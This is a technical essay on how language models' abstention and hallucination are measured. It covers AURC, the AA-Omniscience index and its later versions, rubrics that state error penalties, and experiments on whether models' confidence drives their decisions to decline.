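A net score describes a single balance between answers and refusals, whereas the risk-coverage curve covers every balance that a given ranking of the answers allows. For a test of n questions, the area under the curve is

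$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}$$

Suppose a system gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers among the first one, two, three, four and five are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is 0.20. If the two wrong answers had come last, the AURC would have been 0.13, and if they had come first, 0.71. Confident errors raise the AURC most because they count in more of the shares. The ideal order doesn't bring the AURC to zero here, since the measure also depends on accuracy.

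With many questions the sum becomes an integral, which is where Model A's AURC of 0.21 comes from. At a coverage x above one half, its errors are 0.05 from the easy half plus 0.8 for each hard question included, or 0.8x − 0.35 in total. Dividing by x gives the selective risk, and

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^{0.5} 0.1\,dx + \int_{0.5}^{1}\left(0.8-\frac{0.35}{x}\right)dx$$
$$\approx 0.05 + 0.157 \approx 0.21.$$

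AURC counts as an abstention metric, but the system being tested never abstains. The evaluator requires an answer to every question and withholds some of the answers afterwards. The two copies of Model A would have the same AURC, just as they have the same Brier score. Anyone who objects to proper scoring rules because they don't test the system's own decisions about whether to answer can object to AURC for the same reason.

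A model's behavior can still supply points on the same graph, without anyone asking it for a probability. GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 37% and a selective risk of 57% when it was given only the question. When it was told to guess, its coverage was 98.5% and its risk was 78%. If it had declined questions at random, its risk would have stayed near 78% at the lower coverage, so the 21-point drop measures how well it chose when to answer. The two points for o4-mini, at coverages of 97% and nearly 100%, are too close together to show much about its ability to choose.

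### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis built around the net score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones and selected for difficulty. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

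A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of each, the Omniscience Index is

$$\text{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

It runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct replies, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8, neither gain nor lose points. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate,

$$H = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

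which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get fully right. The denominator includes refusals, which selective risk leaves out. With accuracy A as a fraction, the two formulas combine to

$$\text{OI} = 100\,[A - H(1-A)].$$

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, it covered 36 models, and only three scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the models. The last two index values come from putting the rounded rates into the combined formula.

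| Launch results, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

The benchmark's questions were chosen to be hard for the models of the day, so scores near zero do not mean that these models were wrong half the time in ordinary use.

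Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate of all. Out of every 100 questions, it got 16 right and about 22 wrong, and it declined most of the rest. Leaving partially correct replies aside, about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Haiku gave far fewer answers, but a user who got an answer from either model had about the same chance of being misled.

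At a threshold of 0.75, ranking by hallucination rate would put Model B ahead of Model A, even though Model B gives users no answers. Model B declines all 100 questions and has a rate of 0, the best possible. Model A gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and its rate is 5/55, or 9%.

Defenders of the benchmark reply that nobody should rank models by this rate. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) called the index "the key metric we report", and on the index Haiku was below zero and well behind Claude 4.1 Opus. This reply works against models that decline a lot, but less well against one that declines everything. Such a model would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth of 36. They add that no model came close to this. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest 65%. They also consider deducting only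 half a point for an error, which would raise the score of a model that answers everything and gets half right from 0 to 25, while one that declines everything would stay at 0.

The zero is defensible because, if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. The awkward ranking in 2025 arose because most models did poorly on these questions, and it did not last. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on the original benchmark, with a score of 33.

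The benchmark has more trouble with replies that fall between an answer and a refusal. In one example from the grading model's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, and replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader has to mark the reply as not attempted. The reply gets no credit, even though a reader with no idea of the answer would have learned a good deal from it. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is a deliberate simplification, and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

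### Version 1.1 and the composite index

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the index, with 3,000 questions, and renamed it the Net Score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and warns against comparing scores across versions. Most models score lower on the new set because the easy questions are gone.

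In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini thus persists in much stronger models, with Fable 5.1 nine points ahead of Carbon on accuracy but eight points behind on net score.

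Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. It made so few errors that it could have missed the top three only if it answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly. Command A+, which has the third-lowest hallucination rate at 14%, is also outside the top three.

Artificial Analysis also combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the exams that give no credit for abstaining. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5, while the net score is not used. The hallucination rate therefore can't be defended as only a secondary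 figure in the company's most general ranking.

A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would get 5 of those 15 points, more than the 4.5 for a model that answered everything and got 45% right. A correct answer can even lower the combined score. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals, close to the figures for Fable 5.1, gets 6.80 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56 for its hallucination rate, or 8.36 in all. If it answered one of the ten declined questions correctly, its accuracy points would rise to 6.90, but its 22 errors would be divided by 31 instead of 32, so its hallucination points would fall to 1.45 and its total to 8.35. On the net score, the same answer would raise the model from 46 to 47.

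Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. The Intelligence Index gives some support to that worry. Only 5 of its 100 points depend on the hallucination rate, and the published rules for the other eight evaluations describe no credit for declining to answer. One of them, a revised version of HLE, prompts the model for a confidence score with each answer, but Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is right.

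### What developers report

The large developers have handled abstention differently in their publications. OpenAI reported accuracy, errors and abstentions separately when it compared o4-mini with its successor. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, trace the net score to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the testing report a developer issues with a model). They cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of a developer using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which SimpleQA's creators had not intended.

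OpenAI's ranking is compatible with any positive penalty for errors, so a model that answers at 51% confidence and one that declines at 89% can both follow it. Anthropic's net score sets the threshold for answering at 50%, but that threshold does not suit every use, as Kalai and colleagues object.

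## The case for stating the error penalty in the question

People who sit an exam usually know the penalty for a wrong answer. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams deduct marks for errors or give credit for blanks, as the American SAT once did, and candidates can read this in the instructions. A language model taking a benchmark usually has no such information, and Kalai and colleagues propose including it in the question. They call a rubric open if the question makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and closed if it does not.

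Their 2025 preprint suggests an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then explains that an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An ordinary accuracy test can also state its rubric. The 2026 paper in *Nature* words such a rubric as "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)".

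Kalai and colleagues would put this wording into benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, instead of building more hallucination tests. One extra test is enough for some faults, such as opening too many replies with "Certainly", because a developer can measure the habit and train it away with hardly any effect on other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which noted that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

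Developers could instead change how models are trained. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, suggests in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warns that this might have other undesirable consequences.

### Why a hidden penalty is not enough

A grader could deduct points for errors without telling the model how many, but the right deduction depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, points out that even a single question can have different stakes. A wrong birthday seldom matters, but it could matter a great deal if a hospital needs the date to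 verify a patient's treatment.

Developers are therefore unlikely to agree on one hidden penalty. If the question states the penalty, grading is objective even if the value is somewhat arbitrary or even random.

Model A illustrates how a hidden penalty affects a model that predicts its own errors well. Suppose three copies of it take the 100-question test under four penalties. One copy answers every question, one always declines the hard questions, and one uses the rubric to decide which questions to answer.

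| Score per question | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |
| Always declines the hard questions | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Follows the stated rubric | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

Without a stated penalty, the model must use one policy. Answering everything scores better if L is below 0.25, and declining the hard questions scores better if L is above it. With a stated penalty, the same model can get the best score in every column. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

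Some proponents of stating the penalty say only that a single model "may" be best at every stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* cites the counterargument that a model with limited capacity cannot learn the best behavior for every penalty at once, although its own method is meant to train one model for all of them.

### Penalties and credits

The exam with a three-point penalty and the exam with 75% credit for a blank are two cases of a general rule. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong one costs b and an abstention earns c. Answering is better than abstaining when

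$$pa-(1-p)b>c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{b+c}{a+b}.$$

An error penalty has a = 1, b = L and c = 0, which gives a threshold of L/(1 + L). An abstention credit has a = 1, b = 0 and c = t, which gives a threshold of t. The two rubrics therefore create the same incentive whenever

$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose one rubric deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, and another gives 0.75 points for abstaining. Both give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 under the penalty, against 0 for abstaining, and 0.8 under the credit, against 0.75, so both rubrics favor answering. At 70%, the figures are −0.2 against 0 and 0.7 against 0.75, so both favor abstaining.

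The formula also applies when a rubric changes the reward for a right answer. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests memory in models that process both images and text, uses one prompt that gives 3 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another that gives 1 and −4. Abstaining earns 0 in both, so the confidence thresholds for answering are 25% and 80%. The prompts also include these percentages.

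The equivalence between error penalties and abstention credits holds for a system that maximizes its expected score, but a language model may react to the wording. Kalai and colleagues used abstention credits in their main experiment because they found credits simpler to understand. A small trial with penalties suggested similar performance. *I-CALM* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. Adding an abstention credit to the prompt lowered the share of given answers that were wrong, at every credit from 0.2 to 0.8, both with and without an error penalty. According to Moon's summary, the paper found that selective answering was far more sensitive to the credit than to the penalty.

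The two scales also differ when a grader averages over several thresholds. The credit score is (1 − t) times the penalty score, plus t, so a one-point gap between two models on the penalty scale at L = 9 is a tenth of a point on the credit scale. An average of penalty scores therefore depends much more on the harshest rubric than an average of credit scores does.

### The experiment on four models

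Kalai and colleagues tested whether open or closed rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They ran the queries in February 2026 with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. (The paper names GPT-5, but a copy of the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2.)

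The technique is a consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers chose this method for its simplicity and acknowledge that others may work better. As a baseline, they averaged the scores of the same two answers without the check, which makes the comparison more precise than using fresh answers would.

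The prompt included only the question under the closed rubric, while the open rubric added the credit for abstaining. This credit was 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the mean score per question at the two lowest penalties, before and after adding the consistency check.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
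| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro (from 28% to 9%) and Grok 4 (from 47% to 15%). With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties.

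The comparison is less clean than it looks. A hidden penalty of 1 would already have favored the check, as the second column shows, so the open rubric was needed only for the check to raise the score at a penalty of zero. The researchers also changed the technique at zero, where abstaining is pointless. The model chose the better of its two answers instead, which gained one or two points. The open rubric therefore rewards a system that behaves differently under different instructions. The gain at zero did not come from abstaining, which cannot improve accuracy.

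Stating the rubric also changed the scores when there was no consistency check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check with a closed rubric. GPT-5 gained 13 points from the rubric and 23 from the check. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because it had declined about a third of the questions when it saw no rubric. Its accuracy gap with Grok 4 shrank from 12 points to 3.

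### High penalties

The closed-rubric answers do not depend on the penalty, so one can rescore them at L = 3 and L = 9 from the table above. Each score is the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong ones. Rounding in the published figures could shift these scores by up to about 0.1.

| Closed rubric, before → after the check | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
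| GPT-5 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

These losses are perhaps unsurprising, since nobody had told the models the penalty for an error. But Kalai and colleagues report that even with the penalty stated, all four models without the consistency check scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

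With coverage κ and selective risk r, the score is

$$\kappa(1-r)-L\kappa r=\kappa\,[1-(1+L)r],$$

which is negative only if r exceeds 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.75, each model was therefore wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it chose to answer, after reading a rubric that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At 0.9, each was wrong on more than a tenth.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It could also mean that a model estimated its chances reasonably well but didn't act on the estimate, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The models did respond to the rubric by abstaining more at higher thresholds in all cases but one. Later tests of other models found weaker responses. In one test, reported in *Good Memory Has ECC*, raising the threshold from 25% to 80% barely changed coverage.

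Negative scores also mean that high penalties are easy to game. Model B cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but by declining every question it would score 0 at L = 3 and L = 9, higher than any of the four real models scores without the check.

### The link to proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule averages over yes-or-no decisions, and each stated threshold tests one of them. With the open rubric, the decision is observed in what the system does, whereas with a scoring rule, the decision it should make is inferred from a number it reports.

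The abstention credit makes the link exact. Its scores of 1, 0 and t are the rescaled scores from the argument for proper scoring (1 − t, −t and 0) with t added to each. If a system answers exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(\text{accuracy}-\text{Brier score}).$$

Model A averages 0.7125 when it follows the rubric. A copy that ignores the rubric and answers everything gets 0.55, because it never earns the credit for declining. A copy that always declines the hard questions gets 0.45 + 0.5t, which averages 0.70, and a copy that declines everything averages 0.50. All these copies have the same Brier score, but testing them with open rubrics can show which ones act on their probabilities.

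This information takes more runs to collect. Testing four penalties requires four runs and samples only four points on the scale, while one run with honest probabilities covers every threshold.

Tests with open rubrics can still fail to distinguish the two copies of Model A. In the chat product, one copy declines the hard questions and the other answers everything. If both follow a rubric whenever they see one, both average 0.7125, and only a test that omits the rubric would show the difference.

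### Users who state no threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede much of this point. They write that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use because people rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions. A closed test with penalties suited to each question could also measure whether a model, without being told to, takes more care with an elevator's weight limit than with an acronym. They add that assessing the different harms would be hard. A company that builds a product on a model could state a threshold in its standing instructions so users would not have to, but a general chatbot serves people with very different needs.

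Open rubrics therefore do not settle how often a model should decline when a user gives no instructions, and some published reactions concern this default. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Hacker News commenter on OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, in which the newer model declined 52% of the questions: "Nobody would use something that did that". Open rubrics partly answer this objection, since GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped declining when its instructions told it to guess.

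In remarks that IBM published, Kate Soule, who manages its Granite models, said that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. She called for evaluations that help developers find a middle ground. Testing at several penalties partly meets that need. At L = 0, for example, a model that always declines scores 0, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71.

Another reservation is that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse. The 2025 preprint calls this a "false trichotomy". It treats a small slip like a gross error, and a biography with one false statement like one with ten. It also has no place for other responses, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user what they meant. Kalai and colleagues defend the simplification as an improvement on grading that recognizes only right and wrong. They also do not think that stating a probability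 always solves the problem, since few people would want to hear that a chatbot is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

Vempala, of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests, but the other three authors did the work at OpenAI. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads OpenAI's article on the preprint as both a technical contribution and a statement of the company's position, inviting people to rethink how they use language models. OpenAI has a stake in how others grade its models, but the experiment's results do not obviously favor OpenAI's models. Stating the rubric improved accuracy most for Anthropic's model, and GPT-5 was among the models that scored below zero at the higher penalties.

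## Whether models abstain when their confidence says they should

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero at high stated penalties, either because they overestimated their chances of being right or because they did not act on their estimates.

Much of the dispute over proper scoring depends on whether a model's refusals follow from its confidence. If they do, a good score for the confidence already covers most of what an evaluator wants to know about the refusals. Otherwise, as with the copy of Model A that answers everything, the evaluator also has to check whether the model actually answers or refuses.

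A model can base its decision to abstain on its confidence and still use the wrong threshold. For example, it might decline whenever it is less than 90% sure, even though the prompt tells it to answer when it is at least 50% sure. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether confidence influences abstention and whether the model abstains at the right level of confidence.

### Confidence predicts abstention

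Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. At first the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to its choice. They used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match the models' actual accuracy. Then they repeated the test with a fifth option that let the models abstain.

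GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When allowed to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, and the confidence recorded beforehand helped predict which ones. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor measured, including the question's difficulty and subject matter. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The other models showed a similar pattern.

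To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's activations, the internal values from which it computes its reply. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest intervention toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest intervention toward high confidence.

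The evidence for causation is a little weaker than the size of that swing suggests. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. The difference in activations may therefore represent the decision to abstain as well as the confidence behind it.

These results help the case for proper scoring, because the confidence it would grade does seem to influence whether a model abstains. But GPT-4o used its confidence poorly. Although it declined more than half of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Its recorded confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. If that held on the test questions, an external filter that kept the 434 most confident answers out of 1,000, the same number GPT-4o gave, would have had an accuracy of at least 81%. (With 637 right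 and 363 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.90 allows at most 81 wrong ones among the top 434.) The prompt may explain part of this gap, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the recorded probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A proper scoring rule applied to only one of these signals would miss part of what the decision to abstain depends on.

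### Thresholds in the prompt

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline. Leaving out a term for the question's difficulty, and with everything in percent, their estimate is

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6.$$

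If a model follows the instruction exactly, its T₅₀ equals its confidence. GPT-4o's T₅₀ was 46% when the model was 80% confident and about 10% when it was 60% confident. In the same experiment, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, a result Moon cites.

The models departed from the instruction in different ways, with multipliers of 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's response to thresholds depends on that choice of wording.

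*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that stating a penalty in points had even less effect. The experiment asked ten models to answer three sets of questions, including HLE, and state their confidence, while the penalty for an error varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' confidence and rate of abstention both changed little with the penalty. Confidence shouldn't change, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but abstention should have risen steeply.

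The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if an external threshold had correctly used their stated confidences to decide when to abstain. The table shows results for the four models with the lowest Brier scores on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. These results are scaled for the size of the penalty, and a model that declined every question would get 0.

| | Average confidence | Brier score | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold |
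|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.33 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.42 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.52 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.49 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

The external threshold reverses the order of these four models. GPT-5-nano has the best Brier score and does best when the threshold is applied to its confidence, but it does worst when it chooses for itself whether to abstain. Its Brier score is therefore a good guide to its value for a user who filters answers by confidence, but not to its behavior without a filter.

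The filter raised the scores of all ten models, which supports the advocates of proper scoring, but none reached zero. Their stated confidences were much too high, with calibration errors of 0.47 or more on HLE. At a penalty of 10 points, the filter releases only answers with a stated confidence above 91%, and too many of those were wrong. The models therefore overstated their confidence and also failed to act on it. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal estimate, which could fit its decisions better.

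### Arithmetic in isolation

Models may fail to adjust to a penalty for wrong answers because they cannot work out whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected score. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models from 2024, using multiple-choice questions. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise a model's score. On GPQA, the models still answered between 58% and 94% of the questions.

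The researchers then replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four options, such as boxes to open, and kept the points at stake the same. The models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they could turn down a bad bet when there was no question to answer.

This result suggested splitting the task into three prompts, one to answer the question, one to estimate confidence and one to decide whether to submit the answer. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, using three prompts raised GPT-4o's mean score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same three steps in a single prompt gave −3.29, no better than before. Across all six models, using three prompts raised the average from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than declining every question.

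The separate prompts slightly reduced scores when the penalty for errors was small. When a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 1/9, so even a random guess among four options is worth making. The average score on GPQA fell from 0.40 to 0.36 because the models declined some questions they should have answered.

For supporters of open rubrics, these experiments mean that a stated penalty tests several skills at once, so a low score does not show which skill failed. Wu and colleagues got better decisions by moving the last step into a separate prompt. This is close to the external threshold that advocates of proper scoring prefer, but a language model still applies the threshold.

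### An instruction that names the reply

Models can also abstain more under a stated rule for reasons that have little to do with the rule. Moon, an independent researcher, tested this on 12 checkpoints: four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three successive stages of post-training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with an abstention credit equal to the threshold. Half of the prompts also had a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

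The table gives the share of 500 short factual questions that the models declined. It also includes three of the eight other models in the study.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B), without / with | 6% / 18% | 17% / 38% | 16% / 40% | 14% / 41% |
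| Qwen3-14B, without / with | 7% / 42% | 19% / 63% | 17% / 66% | 19% / 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B, without / with | 6% / 90% | 40% / 97% | 36% / 98% | 37% / 98% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention among the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

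With the line, the checkpoints already declined 93% of the questions at the lowest threshold, so their abstention rate could rise only a little. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B could have abstained much more often, but their abstention rates rose by only 2.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

A flat rate could be compatible with the rule if a model believed that nearly every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. This could explain the results for one checkpoint, the released version of OLMo 3 7B, which would have been right on only 32% of the 483 questions it declined at a threshold of 0.5 with the line. It doesn't explain the results for prompts without the line. A model with fixed beliefs cannot follow the rule and also answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. On average, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that the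 stated threshold might change a model's beliefs. The count also depends on how the grader identifies an abstention, since many replies were only indirect refusals.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the models abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as a point penalty, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. They abstained 55% of the time when the prompt mentioned no threshold but told them to admit when they did not know the answer.

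Abstention is hard to score directly because adding one line to the prompt changes the same checkpoints from answering most questions to declining nearly all of them. A net score measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to behavior under another. Open rubrics partly solve this problem, because an evaluator can hold the wording fixed and vary only the threshold. Without that comparison, a high abstention rate at one threshold can be mistaken for following the rule.

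### When the prompt gives the probability

A model that is told how likely its answer is to be right only has to compare two numbers to decide whether to abstain, without estimating its own knowledge. Moon showed the checkpoints their own answers with a stated probability between 20% and 95%, added the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model switch from answering to abstaining when its stated probability is between 50% and 90%, and should make no difference otherwise. Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell in the first case and subtracted the fall in the second. A model that applies the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model can score well below 1 if it responds gradually around the right thresholds, but the checkpoints' thresholds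 were also wrong.

The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described the situation without a question or an answer, which fits the pattern Wu and colleagues found with their gambles. The checkpoints from two of the four models, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, gave about as much weight to their own opinion of the answer as to the stated probability, so the test doesn't isolate the comparison of the two numbers for those two models.

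Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on this test. Both could apply a threshold to a given probability to some extent, but the threshold barely affected their abstention on ordinary questions. Training a model to compare a probability with a threshold may therefore do little to change how it abstains.

### A threshold outside the model

If models do not apply thresholds reliably, a program can do it for them. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded P(True), the probability it gave to "true". Moon used graded answers from the same set of questions to adjust these probabilities so that they approximated the actual frequency of correct answers, and released an answer only when its adjusted probability exceeded t.

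With this filter, the checkpoints answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while with the "I abstain" line they answered between 7% and 9% at every threshold. On the scale of the abstention credit, the filter scored 0.067 points per question higher than the "I abstain" line at 0.5, and all 12 checkpoints improved. At 0.75 the gain was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 it was 0.006.

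The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two at the same coverage, the filter was not clearly better at choosing which answers to give. The adjustment was essential, because a filter on the unadjusted P(True) scored 0.65 at a threshold of 0.75, below the 0.75 that declining every question would score.

The filter also has to suit the questions. Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than either the "I abstain" line or declining everything. When adjusted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter was cautious and beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5.

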